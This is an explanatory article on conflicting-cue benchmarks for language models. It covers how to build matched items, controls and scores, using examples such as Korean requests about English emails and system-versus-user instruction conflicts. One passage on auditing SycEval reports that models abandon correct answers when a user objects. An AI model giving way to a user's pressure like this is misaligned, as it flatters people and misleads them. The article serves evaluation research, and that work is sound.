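# Conflicting-cue benchmarks for revealing default behaviours in language models

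## What a conflicting-cue test is and where the method comes from

A conflicting-cue benchmark is a set of test inputs that each contain two signals calling for different responses, and it records which signal a language model's response follows. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) uses inputs of this kind. In one, an English passage about ways to eliminate sample bias is followed by a question in Korean asking whether an AI wrote the passage. The user doesn't specify a language for the answer, so the model could follow the Korean of the question or the English of the passage. Native speakers who judged such prompts for the benchmark expected Korean, but a model can answer in either language.

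Prompts like this are common among people who use two languages. Oh and colleagues looked at 335 real conversations that mixed Korean and English, and the user specified the language of the answer in only 45 of them.

A *cue* is a feature of the input that can influence the response. The example has two cues. The *instruction language* is the language of the user's request, and the *content language* is the language of the text to be worked on. The *response language* is the language of the answer. A *conflict item* is an input in which two or more cues call for different responses.

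The *prompt* is everything a language model receives before it responds. In most products it includes at least a *system message*, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and a *user message*, which the person using the product writes. Training has two stages. During *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant, using example conversations and rewards for good responses. Developers cannot write a rule for every conflict that a prompt might contain, so much of what a model does in such cases is a by-product of these two stages.

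### Why the cues have to disagree

Suppose a tester wants to know which of three simple rules best describes how a model chooses its response language. The table shows the language that each rule produces.

| Instruction language | Content language | Rule 1: match the instruction | Rule 2: match the content | Rule 3: use Korean if any Korean is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | English | English | English |
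| Korean | Korean | Korean | Korean | Korean |
| Korean | English | Korean | English | Korean |
| English | Korean | English | Korean | Korean |

In the first two rows, the cues agree and all three rules give the same answer. Even if a model got thousands of such inputs right, we couldn't tell which rule it fits. The third row separates Rule 2 from the others. Only the fourth row separates Rule 1 from Rule 3, so a researcher who only pairs Korean questions with English texts could mistake a general lean toward Korean for attention to the instruction. This is a real risk, since Oh and colleagues found a lean toward the non-English language in the models they tested.

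An English response to the Korean question is also weak evidence about the model's choice if the model writes poor Korean. Testers therefore add a *control condition*, a matched version of the item that rules out another explanation of the result. In theirs, Oh and colleagues explicitly stated the language they wanted, and all five models then used it almost every time. The models could write in either language, so their failures on the original prompts came from choosing the wrong one.

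### Defaults and errors

A *default* is the response a model tends to give when the prompt does not specify which cue to follow. It is a tendency across many items, so a single response is poor evidence of one. An *error* is a response that breaks a rule that settles the conflict. The prompt may state the rule, as when the user adds "answer in Korean", or the rule may be part of the task, as when the meaning of a sentence decides whether a conclusion follows from it. An English answer to the Korean question reflects a default under the original prompt but is an error once the user has asked for Korean.

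The distinction is less clear in practice, because people often have firm expectations that they never state. For more than 90% of the request templates in OLA's mixed-language tasks, at least two annotators judged that an answer in the wrong language would make them uncomfortable or lead them to reject it. Oh and colleagues score responses against those expectations. This is reasonable, but a low score then means that users don't want the model's default, rather than that the model failed to follow an instruction.

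### Preference, sensitivity and reliance

Three quantities are easy to confuse. *Cue preference* is which of two cues the response follows when they conflict. *Cue sensitivity* is how much the response changes when one cue changes while everything else stays fixed. *Cue reliance* is how much performance falls when a cue is removed or weakened in ordinary inputs.

In an invented example, a model reads product reviews, each with a star rating beside the text, and estimates the buyer's satisfaction from 0 to 100, where anything above 50 counts as satisfied.

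- **Preference.** A glowing text with five stars gets 95. The same text with one star gets 65. The response is still on the side of the text, so the model's preference on this item is for the text over the stars.
- **Sensitivity.** Changing only the stars moved the estimate by 30 points. The model is sensitive to the stars even though its response did not follow them.
- **Reliance.** In ordinary reviews the text and the stars agree. The tester deletes the stars, and the model sorts buyers as accurately as before. The tester then restores the stars and deletes the text, and accuracy again holds steady, because either cue is enough. The model does not rely on the text, in this sense, although it prefers the text under conflict.

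Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, distinguish preference from reliance. They argue that a model may follow one cue in a conflict because that cue is conspicuous, yet rely heavily on another cue in ordinary inputs. Terms vary across this literature. In particular, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, use "sensitivity" in a second sense, to mean how well a model recognises each cue.

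### The Stroop task

The method comes from psychology. Stroop (1935), in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, printed the names of five colours in ink of the wrong colour, so that the word "red" appeared in blue, green, brown or purple. One hundred students took an average of 110.3 seconds to name the ink colours of 100 words aloud, 74% longer than the 63.3 seconds they took when the same colours were printed as plain squares. Conflicting ink barely slowed reading. When 70 other students read the words and ignored the ink, they took only 2.3 seconds longer per 100 words than with black print, a difference that Stroop did not consider reliable.

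Stroop put the asymmetry down to training, since people have far more practice reading words than naming colours. Later experiments support the idea that practice matters. In one that MacLeod describes in *The Stroop Effect*, people learned over several days to call unfamiliar white shapes by colour names. When the shapes were printed in colour, they interfered with naming that colour, and the interference grew with practice.

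In Stroop's task, the instruction specifies which cue to follow. Reading out the word is therefore an error, and the extra time students take measures how hard it is to avoid. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight language models a text version of the task, with a written colour label in place of the ink. The models' accuracy fell from 92.6% when word and label agreed to 55.5% when they conflicted. In the human data used for comparison, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5%.

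The same materials can test a model's defaults if the instruction is removed. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed Stroop images to small open models that accept pictures, and asked "What color is the word in this image?" The question is deliberately ambiguous, since it could mean the colour of the ink or the colour that the word names. On the 90 images where the two conflicted, Kosmos-2 never reported the ink in answer to this question, and LLaVA reported it most often, 54.4% of the time. Teker and colleagues count the ink as the correct answer, even though they designed the question to have two readings. Their test of Qwen2-VL is easier to interpret because the prompt asked for the ink colour outright, so wrong answers are clearly errors. The model gave the ink colour for 60.0% of the conflicting images,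 but for only 31.1% under a longer instruction that also told it to ignore the written word. It always named the ink correctly when word and ink agreed.

### Shape against texture

Cue conflict became a standard tool in machine learning through a study of image recognition. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) examined convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the usual image-recognition systems, trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet. Many researchers believed that these networks recognised objects by their shape. Ordinary photographs could not test this, because a cat in a photograph has both a cat's shape and a cat's fur.

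Geirhos and colleagues separated the two cues with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the surface pattern of another. One of their images has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They used 16 object categories and made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, for a total of 1,280 images. They excluded 80 of these from the analysis because the shape and texture came from the same category and so did not conflict. As a control, they used only source pictures of objects and textures that all four networks under test had already classified correctly.

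The human participants saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 categories. Their instructions favoured neither cue and stated that there was "no right or wrong answer", which makes this a test of defaults. Among responses that matched one of the two cues, people chose the shape category 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

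Geirhos and colleagues tested how firm the defaults were in two follow-up experiments. In the first, they told new groups of participants to go by shape alone or by texture alone. The shape group responded almost exactly like the group with neutral instructions. The texture group still often chose the shape category, so the human default partly persisted despite an explicit rule. In the second experiment, they repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose shape 81% of the time. Since the architecture was the same, this suggests that the networks' original preference came from the training data.

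The networks in that experiment are long out of date, and the experiment itself has drawn criticism. Kim and colleagues found faults in its images and its score. Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time and found that such networks do not rely mainly on texture.

### The move to language

Language researchers first used the same reasoning to expose shortcuts. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right from the meaning, or from the cruder cue that every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. Swapping the two nouns in the first sentence gives "The actor was paid by the judge", which still contains every word of the second sentence but no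 longer implies it.

MNLI, the standard training set for the task, gave models little reason not to rely on word overlap. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples in which word overlap led to the right answer and 261 in which it misled. Their own test set, HANS, has 30,000 examples. In half of them, one of three such shortcuts gives the right answer, and in the other half it gives the wrong one. All four models they tested scored well on MNLI. On HANS, the models were nearly always right where the shortcut worked, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% where it failed, compared with 50% for guessing. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS and did about equally well on both halves, so people found the examples somewhat hard, but not much harder where the shortcut failed.

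HANS has correct answers, so a low score means the model made errors. BERT, an early pretrained language model, did best of the four models tested, but it got every example wrong in which the subject and object swapped places. Other research had shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues blamed the training data more than the model's capacity. Adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set fixed most of the problem. Researchers still use HANS as a diagnostic. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the HANS examples where word overlap misleads, though the HANS score varied widely between training runs.

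Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested which of two rules a model adopts by default when its training examples support both equally well. Their Mixed Signals Generalization Set trains a model to sort sentences into two classes. In one task, every training sentence in the first class has a main verb ending in "-ing" and has the word "the" before the word "a". The model could learn the grammatical rule, based on the verb, or the superficial one, based on word order. In the test sentences, the two rules give opposite answers. The model's score, from −1 to 1, is the correlation between its answers and those the grammatical rule gives. A score of 1 means that the model consistently generalised by grammar, −1 that it consistently used the surface feature, and 0 that it favoured neither.

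Pairing each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features gives 20 tasks of this kind. Nine control tasks, one per feature, test whether a model can learn each feature when it is the only cue available. Warstadt and colleagues excluded results from models that failed the relevant control. They tested 12 versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, that they had pretrained on between 1 million and 1 billion words, as well as the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

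Most of the models passed most of the controls, including many with little pretraining. Yet all 12 of the smaller-data models leaned toward the surface features when the training examples were ambiguous. Only the public version favoured grammar with any regularity, and even it often favoured surface features. The models needed much less pretraining to represent a grammatical feature than to prioritise it. A few unambiguous examples were enough to change the outcome, and models with more pretraining needed fewer of them. Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the grammatical rule when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training examples supported only that rule, while those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%.

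These results describe models that developers replaced years ago, and they depend on a second round of training for each task. Today's assistants usually receive the instruction, the text and any worked examples in one prompt, so a tester can create the conflict there without retraining the model.

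## Building items in which only the cues disagree

A conflict item is informative only if nothing in it disagrees except the cues. Take an invented example, a short work email:

"Hi all, the budget meeting on Tuesday 10 March has moved to Thursday 12 March at 3 pm. Please send me your figures by noon on Wednesday. Dana"

A user pastes an English email into a prompt and asks in Korean for a summary, without specifying a language for the answer. If the model replies in English, it may be matching the language of the email. It might also default to English everywhere, follow whatever comes first in the prompt, or be poor at summarising English text in Korean. A tester can separate these explanations by writing variants of the prompt that differ in known ways. The underlying task, here the email and the request to summarise it, is called the *base item*.

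### From one email to eight variants

The tester first chooses two cues and checks that no response can satisfy both. The instruction language and the content language work, because a summary cannot be mainly Korean and mainly English. Two length limits might be compatible. For example, if one instruction asks for a single sentence and another for fewer than 40 words, one short sentence obeys both and reveals no preference. Asking for "one sentence" and "exactly three sentences" creates a real conflict. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) applies this principle in 1,080 scenarios about conflicting instructions. In each scenario, the options differ in one property of the response, such as the capitalisation of a field name, so a response can match at most one of them.

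Next, the tester lists the base item's content separately from its wording: a budget meeting, its old and new dates, the time, the deadline and the sender. These facts stay the same in every variant. A good summary has to include the new date and the deadline.

The tester then writes the email and the request in both languages and combines them. The languages match in two of the four combinations and conflict in the other two. The conflicting combinations, a Korean request about an English email and an English request about a Korean email, form a *direction swap*, in which the cues trade values. The tester needs both to distinguish a model that follows the language of the request from one that tends to answer in Korean whatever that language is. A model that answers 90% of the Korean requests in Korean, but only 10% of the English requests in English, has a general tendency toward Korean.

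Swaps are just as useful when the cues are not languages. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) ran each of its 41 conflicts between system and user messages in both directions. Otherwise, a model's tendency to write prose rather than computer-readable data would look like a tendency to follow whichever message asked for prose. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses prompts with two false claims, one from the user and one from another source. It balances which source makes each claim and which claim appears first.

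The next thing to vary is the order of the request and the email. Placing the request above the email in one version and below it in another doubles the four variants to eight. Oh and colleagues did this for every request in the part of OLA that pairs a request with a separate text. In their single-sentence prompts, which mix the two languages, models were more likely to answer in the language of the last word. A tester who always put the Korean request last could mistake a similar order effect for attention to the request.

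The meaning must stay fixed while the words change. *Isolating the Language Shell* (2026), a study of training data for multilingual reasoning, expresses this requirement as *y* = *R*ₛ(*c*), where *c* is the content, *s* is the form of language in which it appears, and *R*ₛ is the process of putting the content into that form. Matched variants may differ only in *s*. For the email, *c* is the list of facts and *s* is English or Korean.

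There are two ways to meet this requirement. *Isolating the Language Shell* derives every version from one English original and excludes solutions that a model generated separately in the target language. In *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote their English and Chinese items from a shared specification rather than translating one into the other. Working from a single original keeps the content close but can produce stilted translations. Items written from a specification should sound more natural, but their content can differ more. Zhan and colleagues had a second author check every variant against the specification.

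### Full crossing

Now suppose the user names a language for the answer, as in "Summarise this email in Spanish". Language has three roles in this prompt: the instruction language, the content language and the required response language. If English, Korean and Spanish can each fill any role, *full crossing* means building all 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 variants of the prompt.

| Which languages differ | Variants | Example: request, email, required answer |
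|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Korean, Korean, Korean |
| Only the instruction language | 6 | Korean, English, English |
| Only the content language | 6 | English, Korean, English |
| Only the response language | 6 | English, English, Korean |
| All three | 6 | Korean, English, Spanish |

Zhan and colleagues' benchmark, MTM-Bench, crosses English, Spanish and Chinese in this way. Its 90 base items yield 2,430 prompts.

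A tester who built only the example in the last row and saw the model fail could not tell whether the cause was the Korean request, the English email, the Spanish answer or the number of languages. With full crossing, nine variants require a Spanish answer and nine require an English one, and each group contains every combination of request language and email language once. If the model does worse on the Spanish group, the request and email languages therefore can't explain the gap. Comparing the rows of the table then shows whether the number of languages matters. In MTM-Bench, it mattered little once the response language differed from the other two.

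These 27 variants test whether the model follows instructions, since the prompt states the response language. To test defaults, the tester deletes "in Spanish". That leaves two roles and nine variants, six of which are conflict items.

Crossing can also show that the same language has opposite effects in different roles. Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, gave models a high-priority instruction and a lower-priority one that contradicted it. They used six languages in each position, making 36 ordered pairs. In one part of the study, the system message conflicted with the output of a tool (a program the model can call). Moon and colleagues measured the share of a model's conflict-free performance that remained after they added the conflict. When both instructions were in English, 55.1% remained. Pairing an English system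 message with a Hindi tool output raised this to 65.6%, but reversing the languages lowered it to 51.1%. Testing only one of these mixed pairs could have led them to conclude that mixing languages helps, or that it hurts, depending on which pair they chose.

The comparison is fair only if every variant produces a usable response. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) crosses two prompt languages with two response languages. Some models refused a few questions in Norwegian, so the analysis drops a question for a model if any of that model's four responses is missing. It also leaves out requests for a translation into Norwegian, because those requests already specify the response language.

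Full crossing quickly increases the number of variants. Printing the request above the email in one version and below it in another would turn 27 variants into 54. Zhan and colleagues always put the instruction first, so their results cannot separate the effect of being the instruction from the effect of coming first.

### Control conditions

The same email can test cues other than language. In a second version, the system message specifies one-sentence summaries, and the user message specifies a summary of exactly three sentences. The table lists controls for both versions.

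| Control condition | What the tester does with the email | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Each cue alone | Gives only the system message's limit, then only the user's | The model cannot follow one of the instructions |
| Both instructions in one message | Puts both limits in the user message | One limit wins because of what it asks for, whatever its source |
| Explicit instruction | Adds "answer in Korean" to the Korean request about the English email | The model cannot write a Korean summary of an English email |
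| Reversed order | Moves the request from below the email to above it | The model follows whatever comes first, or last |
| Filler | Adds a sentence of similar length that asks for nothing | Extra text changes the response, whatever its content |

The first and third controls both test ability, but they are not interchangeable, because a model might answer Korean requests about Korean emails perfectly and still be unable to summarise an English email in Korean. Only the explicit instruction tests that skill on the conflict item itself. For the length limits, testing each cue alone is enough. All eight models tested by Balp-Straffon and colleagues followed single instructions at least 94% of the time, so inability could not explain why some rarely obeyed the system message in a conflict.

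Putting both instructions in one message tests whether their source affects which one the model follows. Suppose the system message asks for one sentence, the user message asks for three, and the model writes one sentence 60% of the time. If it does so equally often when the user message contains both requests, putting the request in the system message gave it no extra authority. Balp-Straffon and colleagues measure the effect of the system message by taking the rate when the requests are in separate messages and subtracting the rate when they are in the same message.

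That subtraction has a weakness, because merging two messages changes more than the source. Laddha and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, most of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 26 set-ups. They sent two conflicting lines, one from the user and one from a saved memory note, in either one message or two. Among responses that followed one of the lines, between 72% and 95% followed the first line when both were in one message, compared with between 23% and 63% when they were in separate messages. Both lines always had the user role, so the boundary between the messages made the difference. A one-message control therefore needs both orders, and ideally a companion version with two separate user messages.

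Adding text to an item can change how a model handles conflicting cues, even if the text is irrelevant. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) added irrelevant text to scenarios with conflicting reports, and one model's sensitivity to the order of the reports fell from 41.8 to 16.0 percentage points. Tests of added information should therefore compare it with filler of the same length as well as with the original prompt.

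### Items with and without an expected answer

When a user asks in Korean for a summary of Dana's English email, most people would expect the summary in Korean. If the user asks in Korean for a more polite version of the email, most people would expect it in English, because the user presumably wants to send it. Both items contain the same conflict between Korean and English, but the task changes which language people expect.

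Oh and colleagues turned this intuition into a rule that the response should be in the instruction language when the task helps the user understand a text, and in the content language when the task reworks the text. They checked the rule with native speakers, who could choose English, Korean or "either", and kept the requests on which the speakers agreed. The scores therefore describe cases with a shared expectation and give little information about requests on which bilingual people differ.

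A rule can also determine the expected answer without annotators. Moon and colleagues assume that the system message outranks the user, who outranks the output of a tool, and they count any departure from that ranking as an error. Items with an expected answer support claims about errors, or about how well a model serves its users, but these claims are only as sound as the rule. Someone who rejects the ranking can still use the data, but only as a record of which source the model followed.

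Other items deliberately have no correct answer. Suppose two colleagues reply to Dana's email. Ana writes that the meeting is now on Thursday, Ben writes that it is on Friday, and the only other evidence in the prompt is their track records. Ana's past messages about meetings were right seven times out of eight, and Ben's four times out of eight. The tester asks which day is better supported, then swaps the track records and asks again. If the answer changes from Thursday to Friday, the model is sensitive to track records, but if it stays at Thursday, the model is choosing on some other basis. The tester can't count either answer as an error, because a source with a good record is sometimes wrong.

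Zhang and colleagues give each model 24,000 requests, of which 9,000 have no correct answer and 15,000 do. Some of the 15,000 ask which source has the better record, and others add a trusted report that settles the dispute. Because both kinds of request come from the same scenarios, the benchmark can distinguish a model that fails to notice a track record from one that notices it but does not use it. However, the requests with no correct answer offer only two options, so a model that would otherwise reply that the evidence is balanced has to pick a side, and its choice then looks like a preference.

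### How construction goes wrong

**Translation can change the meaning.** If Dana had written "next Thursday", English readers could disagree about whether the meeting was this week or the week after. The usual Korean translation means Thursday of next week, so the two versions would no longer contain the same facts. Writing "Thursday 12 March" avoids this problem. A native speaker of each language should also compare the finished text with the list of facts. Zhan and colleagues had no native Spanish speaker and produced their Spanish items with GPT-5.4 and Google Translate, so awkward wording could account for some of the models' difficulty with Spanish.

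Even a faithful translation can contain an unintended cue. In a pilot for OLA, annotators took the language of a single word, such as "essay" in "write an essay", as a sign of the language the user wanted, so Oh and colleagues rewrote those requests as questions.

**One cue can be more prominent than the other.** Dana's email is several times as long as the request to summarise it, so most of the prompt is in the content language. This could matter, since Oh and colleagues found that the share of each script in a mixed sentence correlated with the response language. Pairing short and long emails with short and long requests would vary length separately from role. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes a benchmark called Control Illusion that similarly varies its instructions, giving each constraint either as a short line or inside a longer, more detailed passage.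 Balp-Straffon and colleagues also vary emphasis, using five wordings for each side of the conflict.

Unintended differences in wording can be easy to miss. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) audited SycEval, a benchmark of how often models give up an answer when a user objects. In the original results, models gave way more often when the objection came before their answer than when it came after. But in the two mildest of SycEval's four strengths of objection, only the early version names the user's preferred answer. Gupta and colleagues added a late objection that also names an answer. Naming an answer raised the rate at which models adopted the user's answer by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When both versions named one, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five set-ups.

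The same audit found a problem with instructions added only to make grading easier, such as a request to reply with a single letter. When this instruction was moved from the objection into the original question, one model gave way 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often on the same 36 questions. Its wording also changed slightly, so position may not explain the whole effect. For the email, a line such as "return only the summary" should stay in the same place in every variant, and the tester should try a second placement to see whether the result holds.

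Source can be confounded with position. A system message normally comes first, carries a special role and reads like a policy, and any of these could explain why the model ignores the one-sentence limit. Laddha and colleagues separate these factors by sending the same text, with the same label, as an ordinary user message, both before and after the opposing instruction. Where the model's format allows it, they also place the system message last.

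In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed an instruction at the start over a conflicting one less often when the first was a real system message than when it was a labelled user message. The drop appeared in all 26 set-ups and ranged from 6 to 49 points. But the software also inserts tool descriptions into the system message, so the two versions differ in what surrounds the instruction. The drop did not appear in formatting tasks, which offer no tools. An instruction about the length of a summary is closer to those, so the result for tools may not apply to it.

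**The items can be unlike anything users write.** Few people would send a model two bare, contradictory sentences about the length of a summary. Oh and colleagues took their 60 request templates from real conversations, although GPT-4o wrote the texts that accompany them. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 80 of their 500 scenarios in more natural prose but still controlled every detail.

A stronger check is to run the same conflict both on its own and in a realistic setting. Laddha and colleagues did this for 50 scenarios, placing each instruction inside text such as a 200-word system prompt. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models then followed the system instruction 15 to 30 points less often, while the other models showed changes in both directions. In the email example, the one-sentence limit would go inside a full set of office-assistant instructions, and Dana's message inside a longer thread. The longer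 prompt may bring back stray cues, so the tester should keep the short version for comparison.

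## Turning responses into scores

To score a model, a person or an automated grader must first decide which cue each response followed. In one version of Dana's email, the system message asks for a one-sentence summary and the user message asks for exactly three sentences. If the model writes one sentence, it followed the system message, and if it writes three, it followed the user. But it may also write two sentences, refuse, or open with a remark that its instructions contradict each other. The rule for classifying such responses can change a score by several points.

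### Classifying a response

The cheapest classifier is a short program that applies a fixed test. Balp-Straffon and colleagues wrote two tests for each of their 41 conflicts, one for each side. One test checks whether the response is valid JSON, a format for computer-readable data, and another measures the share of letters that are capitals. Separate tests can identify responses that follow neither side. For example, if one instruction requires a keyword at least twice and the other bans it, a response that uses the word once fails both tests.

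Programs like these check the form of a text and can misread its content. A plain word search finds a banned word even when a response quotes it only to promise not to use it. The test for present tense looked mainly for past-tense verbs and passed responses without them, including one written in the future tense. In an experiment that altered a model's internal activity, the model appeared to follow the system message 27.6% of the time under one setting, although 98.3% of its responses there were stuck in repetition. After reading sample responses, Balp-Straffon and colleagues revised the tests for 19 of the 41 conflicts.

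When the cues are languages, the classifier has to identify the language of the response. For OLA, Oh and colleagues split each response into sentences, run a language-identification program called fastText on each one, and take the majority as the language of the whole. The rule is deliberately lenient, so a Korean response that keeps a few English technical terms still counts as Korean, which is reasonable when the user's prompt contained those terms. But the score can also miss smaller faults. When the prompt was a Korean sentence with English phrases in it, about 5% of responses on average contained a stray passage in an unrelated third language, which a majority vote can miss.

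MTM-Bench uses a much stricter rule, under which a single word from the wrong language fails the response unless it is on a list of permitted names. In an answer that should be in Chinese, "327" passes and "Room 327" fails. Zhan and colleagues rescored 1,800 responses with a looser rule to measure the effect of this strictness. All the requests and source texts were in English, and the response had to be in English, Spanish or Chinese. The share of Spanish responses that met every requirement rose from 55.0% to 63.7%, while the Chinese share rose only from 52.5% to 52.7% and the English share stayed at 90.3%. The strict rule therefore accounted for about a quarter of the gap between English and Spanish on these items.

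A response can also contain two languages for a good reason. If a user asks in Korean for a more polite version of Dana's English email, the model may introduce the new version with a line in Korean. Oh and colleagues use GPT-4o to separate such framing remarks from the task content, and then they identify the language of the task content alone. They use this step only where the expected answer is in the content language. When they inspected 652 of these cases by hand, they found 5 errors.

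When a score depends on a response's meaning, testers often use another language model as a judge. Moon and colleagues gave models two conflicting personas and had GPT-5-mini decide which one a self-introduction reflected. In two of MTM-Bench's three task families, Claude Haiku 4.5 marks whether a response has the right meaning. It is instructed to ignore language and format, and it is not shown which model wrote the response. In the third family, the answer is a single value such as a time or a room, so a program can check it.

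To see how much depended on the judge, Zhan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mark the same 32,400 responses again. The two judges disagreed on 2,393 of them, or 7.4%, and in nine out of ten disagreements GPT-4.1 accepted a response that Claude Haiku had rejected. No model moved more than two places in the ranking. The main effect, that the response language affected success more than the content language did, held under both judges, but the margin fell from 8.4 percentage points with Claude Haiku to 5.5 with GPT-4.1.

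### Checking the classifier against people

Members of the MTM-Bench team also audited the labels for meaning, language and format. They read 1,022 responses flagged as borderline during development and 300 routine ones, and changed at least one label in 18.2% of the flagged cases and 7.3% of the routine ones. The routine figure is the better guide to the benchmark as a whole, though with only 300 cases the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 11%. All 22 routine corrections changed whether the response counted as a success overall.

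Among the flagged cases, the auditors agreed with all three labels for 86.9% of English responses but only 78.8% of Chinese ones. This gap matters more than the overall error rate because it can create or hide a difference between languages, whereas an error rate that is the same in every language only makes the comparison less clear. Agreement on the language label was at least 98% in each language, and most corrections concerned meaning or format.

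The auditors could see the automatic labels, which may have biased them towards agreeing with those labels, and Zhan and colleagues did not measure how often two independent auditors would agree. They advise caution when comparing models with similar scores. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-Plus, for example, are only 0.2 points apart in overall success.

### Six scores from one set of responses

Suppose a tester writes 50 emails and turns each into two conflict items. In the first version, the system message asks for a one-sentence summary and the user asks for three sentences. In the second version, the requests trade places. An invented model gives these 100 responses:

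| Version | One sentence | Three sentences | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| System asks for one, user asks for three | 34 | 8 | 8 |
| System asks for three, user asks for one | 24 | 14 | 12 |

The model followed the system message in 34 + 14 = 48 responses, the user in 8 + 24 = 32, and neither in the other 20. In the first of two control conditions, the prompt contained only the system message's limit, and the model obeyed it in 96 of 100 responses. In the second, a single user message contained both limits, with the system message's limit first, and the model followed that limit in 55 of 100 responses.

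| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference ratio | 48 ÷ (48 + 32) | 60% |
| Pass rate, if the system message should win | 48 ÷ 100 | 48% |
| Hierarchy Compliance Rate | 48% ÷ 96% | 50% |
| System Authority Delta | 48% − 55% | −7 points |
| Swap effect | 34 ÷ 50 − 24 ÷ 50 | +20 points |
| Joint success | 43 responses that meet every requirement ÷ 100 | 43% |

The *preference ratio* is *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of responses that follow each cue. It leaves out the 20 responses that followed neither. If the model had followed the system message 6 times, the user 4 times and neither 90 times, the ratio would still be 60%. The ratio also combines the two versions, which gave opposite results. The model followed the system message 34 times and the user 8 times in the first version, but the system message 14 times and the user 24 times in the second. In both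 versions, it followed the instruction to write one sentence more often than the instruction to write three, for a total of 58 responses to 22.

The *pass rate* is the share of all responses that meet a stated criterion, so responses that follow neither cue count as failures. The criterion must specify which cue should win. If the user's request should win, the same responses give a pass rate of 32%. If the other instruction should win, the failures include both the 32 responses that followed the user's request and the 20 that followed neither, which a developer would want to fix in different ways.

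Moon and colleagues introduced the *Hierarchy Compliance Rate*, which divides the score under conflict by the score on the same task without the conflict:

HCR = Score(conflict) ÷ Score(no conflict)

HCR divides the score with a conflict by the score without one because models and languages differ even before a conflict is introduced, and a raw conflict score would mix that difference with the effect of the conflict. The division also removes information about how well the model performs. Suppose a second model keeps to the system message's limit in only 40 of 100 responses without a conflict and in 30 with one. Its HCR is 75%, well above the first model's 50%, yet it breaks the limit more often in both conditions. HCR measures how much the conflict harms performance, so someone choosing a model to deploy also needs the two scores used to calculate it. HCR is also unstable when the score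 without a conflict is low. If the second model had kept to the limit in 36 responses without a conflict instead of 40, its HCR would rise to 83%.

The *System Authority Delta* (SAD) is the score that Balp-Straffon and colleagues get from their one-message control, in which the system message's instruction comes first:

SAD = system compliance − same-message compliance

In the example, SAD is −7 points. The model followed the request more often without the system message, even though the preference ratio of 60% seemed to show that the system message carried authority. The control limits how high SAD can go. A model that already follows the first of two requests 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points, however much weight it gives to system messages. The published SAD values also come only from plainly worded instructions, while the headline compliance rates average over 25 combinations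 of wording, so readers can't subtract one from the other to recover the same-message rate.

The *swap effect* is the change in the model's choice when one cue trades values and everything else stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues use it for scenarios in which one source reports A and another reports B. They exchange the sources' track records and calculate:

Swap effect = Pr(chooses B | B's source has the better record) − Pr(chooses B | A's source has the better record)

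The email example swaps the two limits between the system and user messages. The model writes one sentence 68% of the time when that limit is in the system message and 48% of the time when it is in the user message, a swap effect of 20 percentage points. This score does not require a correct answer, so it suits tests of defaults. It measures cue sensitivity, and a larger value is not necessarily better.

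The swap effect is also a net figure. Suppose 14 of the 50 emails get a one-sentence summary only when the system message asks for it, and 4 get one only when the user does. The difference of 10 emails gives the 20-point effect, even though the summaries of 18 emails changed. An effect of zero could mean that no response changed or that equal numbers changed in each direction. It also doesn't show whether the model detected the cue. When Zhang and colleagues asked models directly which source had the better record, several answered almost perfectly, yet those models' swap effects ranged from 0 to 100 points.

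Unusable responses can also distort the swap effect, because only pairs with two valid choices count. Qwen3.5-4B gave a valid response to 45.7% of requests in this benchmark. Its reported swap effect of 8.6 points therefore covers only the scenarios where both responses were valid, which may not resemble the rest.

*Joint success* is the share of responses that meet several requirements at once. MTM-Bench gives each response a 1 or 0 for meaning, for language and for format, and multiplies the three:

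Joint success = meaning × language × format

One failure makes the product zero. In the example, 48 summaries stayed within the system message's limit, and 43 of those were also in the right language and included the new date and the deadline.

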